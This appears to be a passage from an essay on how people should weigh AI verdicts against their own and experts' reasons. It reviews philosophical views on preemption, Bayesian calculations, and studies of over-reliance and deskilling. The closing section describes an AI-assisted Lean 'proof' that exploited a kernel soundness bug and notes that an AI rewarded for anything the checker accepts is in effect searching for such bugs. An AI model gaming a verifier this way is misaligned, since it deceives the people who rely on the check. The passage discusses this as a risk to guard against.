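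Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities*, argue that an AI system can't have expertise, however accurate it is, because it lacks the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They still allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. They also think a person who has properly mastered an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. This reasonably describes a dermatologist who has used the classifier for years. But calling the pair one agent doesn't help her when she and the classifier disagree, and the clinic would have to measure the pair's accuracy separately.

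Mizrahi rejects Hauswald's revision because language models can't take responsibility for what they say, an objection Sparrow and Flenady also pressed, and because they are "bullshit machines". The phrase draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald's reply, listed by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, since a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and Lackey's Bertha, who mistakes deer for horses but reports them correctly, is a reliable source without good judgement. Indifference to truth is a reason to check a source's accuracy, but it is a much weaker objection once someone has confirmed that the source is accurate.

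Some philosophers argue that AI systems and human experts deserve the same sort of trust, because patients can't follow a dermatologist's reasoning any better than a classifier's. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, objects that sharing some opacity doesn't make both of them black boxes that laypeople should trust blindly. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems could be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Boisseau seems right that opacity doesn't justify trust, since a broken gauge is opaque too. But the patient at the clinic has a reason to trust the classifier, because she has its accuracy figure.

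Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* that as long as medicine looks for causes as well as correlations, AI systems should remain doctors' tools, subject to the authority of medical practice. This seems most plausible for choosing a treatment, where a doctor needs to know what a drug will do. It matters less for diagnosing a mole, because a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis based on correlation was right.

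None of these objections gives the patient a reason to discount a well-measured 90%. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for a system that has demonstrated such reliability. The question is then how such a system's verdict should affect her other reasons.

### Preemption and the track-record argument

Preemptionists say that an authority's verdict should replace the hearer's own reasons. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, developed the idea largely for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski made it central to the theory of belief. In Jäger's formulation, the hearer should adopt the authority's belief, or its level of confidence, and replace her own reasons on the topic with the single reason that the authority holds this view. She needn't forget her old reasons, but she should stop relying on them.

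The main support for preemption is the track-record argument:

1. The authority is right more often than the hearer on questions of this kind.
2. A hearer who always adopts the authority's answer will be right as often as the authority is.
3. A hearer who gives weight to her own reasons will sometimes depart from the authority's answer, and when she does, she will usually be wrong.
4. So she does best if the authority's answer replaces her own reasons.

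Suppose the patient has read about melanoma and judges moles correctly 70% of the time, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Out of 100 moles, the two will disagree on 34, and the classifier will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows it, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgment in one disagreement out of five, her accuracy falls to 86%. The argument works well against people who occasionally overrule a better source because they feel sure.

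The argument for preemption works less well when applied to confidence. When the patient and the classifier agree, they are right 95% of the time, but when they disagree, the classifier is right only 79% of the time. Preemption would have her be 90% confident in both situations. She would give the same answers as someone who weighed both opinions, but she would ignore that disagreement makes the classifier's answer less likely to be right. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's general point that an authority's word supports a claim better when combined with a good independent reason.

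The third premise also fails if the hearer can choose when to depart from the authority. If she does so only when she has good evidence the authority didn't have, she may be right more often than not.

### What the authority has already considered

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption with an argument that doesn't depend on track records. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had such experience too and took it into account. If Sara now adds her experience to his verdict, she will end up at least slightly less confident than he was. Since he was better at weighing the same evidence, her lower confidence is probably a mistake.

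Grundmann compares the expert's verdict to a report about lighting. Fred sees widgets that look red, and then a colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them. The red appearance no longer counts as evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. In the same way, an expert's verdict is supposed to make the layperson's own evidence unusable, not just outweigh it.

Grundmann holds that an expert's verdict preempts only evidence from the expert's own field, and only if the hearer has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational conclusions. He thinks laypeople facing experts typically meet these conditions. But a patient using a skin classifier typically doesn't, because the program's only input is one photograph. The photograph doesn't show that the mole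 began to bleed last week or that her brother had melanoma, which a competent dermatologist would have asked about.

Jäger doubts that we should assume even human experts have considered everything. He retells an anecdote from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet as a trainee pilot. His instructor told him 5,500 feet was enough, sent him by a different route and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but couldn't tell whether the instructor knew his reasons for the original plan.

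Preemptionists warn that a hearer who keeps using her own reasons will count the same evidence twice. Jäger replies that learning that an authority shares her view partly because of reason *r* gives her something beyond *r*. Goldman's formula for a second witness shows when each side is right. The patient's evidence adds something to the classifier's verdict only if that evidence is more or less likely when the verdict is right than when it is wrong. The redness of the mole in the photograph probably adds very little to the verdict of a program that has analysed the photograph, but last week's bleeding may add a lot.

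### Outrageous verdicts and bad authorities

Lackey's best-known objection is that if your doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons, you have none left for rejecting absurd advice. For example, if your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you would need reasons of your own to recognize that something had gone wrong with the doctor, as anyone would.

Zagzebski answers that you can withdraw your judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann thinks this brings back the reasons that preemption excluded. He would let the hearer use only evidence from outside the field, such as other experts' disagreement or a plain contradiction in the advice. He accepts that the hearer will then believe some verdicts that merely sound absurd, but he doesn't consider this a serious problem, because some of them are true. For example, if you tied a rope tightly round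 the equator and then made it 12 metres longer, it could float about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be close to nothing.

When a system outperforms experts, its surprising answers include most of what users can learn from it, but also many of its worst mistakes. The sensible response to a surprising answer is to check it. A user who can't check it should consider how often the system's surprising answers have been right, since that rate can be far below its overall accuracy.

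Lackey also points out that people raised among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and preemption then gives them no way to correct the error. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities because they aren't in a better position to know, though he admits this doesn't help the people who have chosen them. Lange thinks AI makes the problem worse because a human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, whereas an AI system can shape what its users see while seeming objective. He overstates the contrast when he says AI systems lack such signs of failure, because users can expose a chatbot's contradictions by asking the same question repeatedly, though they have to think of doing so.

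Jäger's other objection concerns understanding. A good teacher shows pupils where their reasons fit, rather than wanting them to discard those reasons in favour of her conclusion. A trainee dermatologist who always replaced her own reasoning with the classifier's output would lose understanding in a way that a patient wouldn't, since the patient only wants to know about her mole.

### The total evidence view and Lange's conditions

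The total evidence view, the alternative to preemption, treats an authority's verdict as one strong reason to weigh alongside the hearer's others. Its defenders disagree about how often this amounts to following the authority anyway. Jäger and Dormandy allow preemption when the hearer is clueless and the authority is known to be very reliable. Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that neither adding the authority's verdict to the hearer's own reasons nor replacing those reasons with it works as a general policy.

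Lange has adapted the view to AI. A user should defer to an artificial authority by default, but should withhold or revisit that deference in any of these circumstances:

- The claim lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

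He claims this keeps doctors' skills in use, gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on ethics, and explains why it can be rational to distrust an AI system. He also thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow programs for reading medical images come close.

These rules seem close to Grundmann's preemption. Under both, the patient should use evidence the source lacked, notice when experts disagree, and stop deferring outside the source's field. When none of Lange's conditions holds, his rule is to defer, whatever the patient's own impression of the photograph. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, partly defends a narrowed preemption thesis that also permits disagreement with authorities only in a limited range of cases. So for choosing an answer, Lange's conditions largely reduce to preemption, at least in its restricted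 form.

A difference remains over confidence. Lange describes the system's output as a contributory reason, which should allow the patient to become surer when her own independent judgement agrees with it, but his rule doesn't cover how much surer. His claim about skills also seems optimistic, because a doctor who defers unless an alarm goes off may get very little practice at diagnosing moles, even if she gets plenty at looking for alarms.

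Another weakness of the conditions is that they are all-or-nothing, while evidence comes in degrees. Any system that is right 90% of the time has recurring errors, so a user needs to know whether they cluster in cases like hers. The chance that a case is unfamiliar matters only once it passes the break-even point. If taken strictly, the condition about a "comparably reliable" authority would, contrary to the arithmetic, let the patient ignore any number of dermatologists because each is less accurate than the classifier.

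### One system against two experts

Suppose each source is equally accurate on melanomas and harmless moles, the odds of melanoma are even before anyone gives a verdict, and the sources make mistakes independently. On the clinic's figures, the classifier's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a dermatologist's has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

If the classifier says "melanoma" and one dermatologist says "harmless", the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of melanoma, or 69%. The patient should side with the classifier, with less confidence than the 90% it would have deserved alone. If a second dermatologist also says "harmless", the dermatologists' ratios multiply to 16. The odds are now 16 to 9 in favour of "harmless", so the probability that the dermatologists are right is

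16/(16 + 9) = 64%

Two weaker sources have outweighed a stronger one. Preemptionists could accept this by treating the pair as a single authority, since two such dermatologists are right 94% of the time when they agree about a mole.

All this depends on the dermatologists making their mistakes independently. They may have trained at the same hospital, or the second may have read the first one's notes. Let *c* be the share of the first dermatologist's mistakes that the second one repeats. They are both wrong about 0.2*c* of moles and both right about 0.6 + 0.2*c*, so their shared verdict has a likelihood ratio of

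(0.6 + 0.2*c*)/(0.2*c*) = 1 + 3/*c*

| Share of mistakes repeated (*c*) | Likelihood ratio of the shared verdict | Chance it is right when the classifier disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 16 | 64% |
| 37.5% | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 7 | 44% |
| 100% | 4 | 31% |

If the second dermatologist repeats more than three-eighths of the first one's mistakes, the patient should go back to trusting the classifier. She probably won't know the exact share, but she can ask whether the second dermatologist knew the first one's opinion before giving a second. A clinic that wants useful second opinions should withhold the first opinion until the second dermatologist has given theirs.

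The classifier and the dermatologists can also make the same mistakes, particularly if the classifier learned from dermatologists' labels. If the classifier gets 10 of 100 moles wrong, a dermatologist gets 20 wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they would share about two. The classifier would then be right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69%. If they shared six mistakes, it would be right in 14 of 18, or 78%. Greater overlap makes the better source more likely to be right when the two disagree, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring, because they are wrong together more often.

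### When several AI systems agree

Patients can collect AI opinions much more cheaply than medical ones. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and err independently, an answer they all give has 729 to 1 odds of being correct, or a probability of 99.9%. Two dermatologists who disagreed could hardly lower that probability.

But suppose that 5% of questions mislead every system and account for half of each system's mistakes, while the other mistakes are independent. When all three systems agree, they are then right 94% of the time, which is odds of about 16 to 1. Two independent dermatologists who are each right 80% of the time deserve almost exactly the same weight when they agree, so if both disagree with the systems, the odds that the systems are right fall back to about even.

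When more systems agree, their answer is slightly less likely to be right. If ten agree, it is right 92% of the time. On an ordinary question, at least one of the ten would probably make a mistake about two times in five, so unanimous agreement is weak evidence that the question is one they all get wrong.

Real systems do share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. The models have since changed, but this last finding gives little reason to hope that better ones will err more independently.

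The 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation for moles. On a yes-or-no question, two systems that are both wrong always give the same answer, so only how often they fail on the same questions matters. With more options, how often they pick the same wrong answer matters too. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they fail independently and choose wrong options at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If each model instead fails on half the questions that the other gets wrong, and they then pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 92% of the time, which makes it about four times as likely to be wrong.

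A hospital can measure both rates by running the systems on the same few hundred cases with known answers. It might find that a less accurate system that makes different mistakes gives a better second opinion than the second most accurate system. A patient can't run this test, so she should treat agreement among chatbots as somewhat stronger evidence than one chatbot's answer, but much weaker than several independent opinions.

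### When private evidence should prevail

A hearer can use the same arithmetic to work out how strong her private evidence must be. If a source is right 90% of the time on cases like hers, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. To reverse its answer to a yes-or-no question, she needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the source is wrong as when it is right. If the source is right 99% of the time, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. Usually, only evidence the source didn't use is strong enough.

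A hearer's private evidence can change what she should do well before it is strong enough to overturn a system's answer. Suppose a classifier gives a patient's mole a 3% chance of being melanoma, and the clinic has found such figures well calibrated. The patient also knows that the mole has doubled in size in two months. Suppose that, among patients whose photographs get this score, 60% of those with melanoma report such growth and 5% of those with harmless moles do. Her evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the odds of melanoma from 3:97 to 36:97, or a probability of about 27%. The mole is still probably harmless, so she shouldn't conclude that she has melanoma, but she should certainly get a biopsy.

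If the classifier had already been given the mole's history and still gave 3%, she should not adjust the figure. If a system accepts new information, the simplest course is to supply the missing fact and ask again, as Lange suggests. With a chatbot, she should state the fact neutrally in a new conversation to reduce the risk of sycophancy.

Some private evidence removes the reason to trust a verdict without supporting a different one. If the patient notices that the nurse photographed the wrong mole, the 3% doesn't apply to the one she is worried about. She needs no medical knowledge to see this, and it holds whether the system is right 60% or 99.9% of the time.

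A layperson may also be able to observe the answer for herself. If a doctor concludes from a brain scan that a patient has no pain, Grundmann agrees that the patient can reject this, because she has better access to her pain than the doctor does. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson may look up on a clear night and see nothing. She may trust her eyes on both Constantin and Grundmann's account and Jäger's, but they disagree about the astronomer's authority. Constantin and Grundmann say the claim has then passed out of the astronomer's field. Jäger finds this odd, since it would mean that the astronomer also loses authority when the layperson looks up and sees the comet.

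Confidence alone doesn't justify overriding a system, and neither does an argument the system has almost certainly weighed already. A hearer who often wants to overrule a system can record those occasions and see how they turned out. If the system gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, overriding it improves her accuracy only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. How often people manage this is an empirical question.

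## How people weigh AI claims in practice

A patient over-relies on the classifier if she follows it when it is wrong about her mole, and under-relies on it if she rejects it when it is right. In a clinic, nobody may know which has happened until the biopsy result comes back. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they know, and often decide, when the advice is right.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

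The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Someone who accepts everything has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, so neither rate means much alone. The gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice shows whether they can tell the two apart. Asking people how much they trust a system can't replace these measures, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

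A high over-reliance rate isn't always a failing. By the track-record argument, people who can't tell when a source more reliable than they are is wrong should accept all its answers, including its mistakes.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let some of them consult a chatbot. The chatbot, which was GPT-4o according to The Algorithmic Bridge, had hidden instructions that made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People who opened the chat followed over 90% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones, so they could barely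 tell them apart.

People can still benefit from such undiscriminating reliance. On these figures, a right answer from the chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowers it by 15, so access helps on average if the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). If people relied in the same way on a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 21 points on average.

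In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments asking 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got almost all these details wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence ratings from about 30 to 76, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

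Financial incentives helped a little. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less, and those with access to it got 17% of the questions right. They still declined to answer only 2% of the questions, so they lost about six cents per question, when saying "I don't know" would have cost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, and it isn't foolish to expect a chatbot to know about films. The effect of the money suggests that carelessness explains part of the result. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the other questions right, though all three failed the hardest one. Newer models therefore give people fewer wrong answers to follow, but this doesn't show that people have become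 better at recognising them.

Specialists sometimes trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own judgement, which would make agreement look more reassuring than it was.

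### Whether people and AI do better together

In experiments, people paired with an AI system have on average done worse than the better of the two alone, although a hospital that gives its doctors such a system usually hopes the pair will beat both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The pairs scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone. They scored 0.46 above the person when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better.

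In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that human-AI pairs scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the pairs scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair was at about the 36th percentile of the better party's scores.

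Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone is slightly unfair to the pair, because the higher scorer in a close contest has often been lucky, but luck probably explains only a small part of the gap. Under the track-record argument, we would expect a loss anyway when people overrule a better source without new evidence. More than 90% of the results came from experiments that never measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person improved on the AI's performance. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to test models that companies have already replaced.

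*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues. Eighty-two doctors in Germany and Norway worked on three published rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with help. Half used Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for sale in Europe for medical use. The others could use anything except language models, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. The doctors with Prof.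 Valmed took 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206 seconds.

Saving nearly two minutes per case at about the same accuracy is a real benefit. But the trial is a poor guide to what a stronger system would do, because Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time, so doctors who copied it blindly would have done just as well. Three cases are also too few to measure anyone's accuracy across rheumatology. The doctors who used the system had an average confidence of 57%, far above their accuracy, and about two-thirds called it trustworthy. Confidence also rose too high in the other group, so the software can't be the only cause of the overconfidence.

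In an earlier trial involving some of the same researchers, however, medical students with a language model diagnosed cases more accurately than both students using conventional resources and the model alone (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*). They also took longer, 505 seconds per case against 287. Perhaps the students spent the extra time questioning the model's suggestions, while the ALLIANCE doctors used their model to finish sooner, but neither trial tested this.

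### Fluent wording, length and visible reasoning

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. In the study, 301 participants read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. They also generally thought the models more accurate than they were on the multiple-choice questions.

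Longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct. Their estimates of whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. When they replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

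Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people neglect what they know. In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the second half of the task, the researchers gave them a score for each candidate's personality and told them the AI didn't have it. The score mattered more than any information the AI had. Participants agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, and about 81.5% when they could read it. The score improved their accuracy by 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden, but by only 15.0 points when they saw long reasoning and only slightly more when they saw short reasoning.

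When participants had information the AI lacked, like a patient who knows that her mole has been bleeding when the classifier has no data on it, seeing the AI's reasoning modestly reduced the benefit of that information, but most of it remained. When participants had no private information, seeing the reasoning slightly raised their agreement with the AI and made them a little more accurate, because the AI's judgments were then better than theirs.

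*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, saw hard science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which answers were right.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
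|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help them do that. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. People who read the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of up to about 14 points between groups could easily be due to chance. The apparent advantage of two-sided arguments in reducing acceptance of wrong answers is within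 that range.

More worryingly, participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the full reasoning in only 56.5%. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided argument after the AI had answered.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that visible reasoning might encourage deference because step-by-step text makes a system appear to think, but that people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do. In a study the paper cites, some clinicians who saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't". The paper also cites dermatology experiments in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

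Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all. This recommendation goes further than the evidence, since their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own. In a 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations, although that comparison was exploratory. Reasons also give people something to check. They seem most likely to mislead people who can't check them or who have information the system lacks.

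### What lay users get from a chatbot

A patient may not benefit from a model's knowledge even if she is willing to follow its advice. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

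Working alone from a full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

Much of the loss happened before the models had given any useful advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

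In their final decisions, users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one in conversation. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at telling the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

All three models are now old, and a newer one that asked about missing symptoms and ended with one clear recommendation might avoid much of this. Better exam scores wouldn't show that it had, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with a model. They also found that AI programs playing patients did better than real users, so MIRA's results call for caution, since another AI program played its patients. However, the participants in their study were reading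 about invented patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully.

### Whether reliance erodes skill

A doctor who relies on AI to find things may get worse at finding them herself, and would then be less able to notice what the AI misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures from the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those from the three months after.

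The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody randomised the doctors or patients, and the review notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have caused the change. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system called GI Genius. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences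 between patients, their rates before and after were almost the same.

This weakens the Polish finding but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also didn't help those doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. For trainees, the effect could be positive. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study used old records and included only six doctors.

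These studies measure how well doctors spot growths, which is a quick visual skill. They can't show whether someone who asks a chatbot for every diagnosis loses the ability to reason their way to one.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Showing how sure a system is helps people judge its answers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates of its accuracy became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found the same pattern. Unlike these participants, a patient who learns that a verdict is doubtful can have a biopsy. But showing confidence helps only if that confidence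 is reliable, and on unfamiliar cases it often isn't.

Some evidence supports asking people for their own judgement before they see an AI's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that "cognitive forcing", a term for various ways of making people think before they accept advice, may reduce over-reliance but takes effort. Deciding first doesn't fully protect people. Chen and colleagues had every participant decide before seeing the advice, and seeing the AI's reasoning still led them to neglect what they knew. Their experiment had no group that skipped the first decision, so it can't show how much that step helped. Hiding the reasoning did help participants who had private information.

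Warnings help less. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a general disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that left the answer implicit. According to Palod and colleagues, these measures reduced over-reliance but didn't make reliance more appropriate overall. The disclaimer's result is unsurprising, because a warning on every answer gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

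Sources are more promising, provided that people open them. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations were visibly inconsistent. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites other work showing that citations can raise trust even when they give weak support. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them.

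Shaw and Nave found that incentives and feedback also reduce over-reliance without removing it, as did Marcoccia and colleagues. A hospital may do better to change how it divides decisions between people and AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement, but that explanation is plausible if each handled the parts it did best. A clinic could test this by dividing cases between the classifier and a dermatologist, then comparing the results with those of dermatologists who review every verdict.

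## Norms for AI claims in science

People are bad at judging an AI system's answer by reading it, but scientists can sometimes test the answer instead. Finding two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a minute by hand. The check is equally reliable whether the primes came from a number theorist or a chatbot.

How much the source of a checked claim matters depends on how often the check lets wrong claims through. Suppose one system gets 10% of hard problems right and another gets 90%, and a check passes every right answer but only one wrong answer in 10,000. An answer that passes is 99.9% likely to be right if it came from the weaker system, and only slightly more likely if it came from the stronger one. If the check is instead a hurried referee who misses half of all mistakes, the figures are 18% and 95%, so the hearer still needs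 to know which system made the claim.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof is the strictest check in use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, generally by computer. In Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, the work goes roughly as follows:

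1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean, mostly using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib.
2. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof, often with small programs called tactics that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the result into a complete record of elementary steps.
4. A program called the kernel goes through that record and rejects it if any step breaks the rules.

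A reader has to trust the kernel and the statement, but not the AI system or the tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. She should also look for extra axioms, which the proof assumes without proving, and for the word "sorry", which marks a missing piece of proof.

The kernel can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. It contained no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), but it exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. They had a fix for Lean within an hour of the bug report.

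A mathematician making honest mistakes would almost never hit two such bugs at once, but an AI system rewarded for anything Lean accepts is in effect searching for them. The kernel's good record with human proofs may therefore overstate how safe it is with AI proofs. Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead readers. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a bug in a function that cuts up text.

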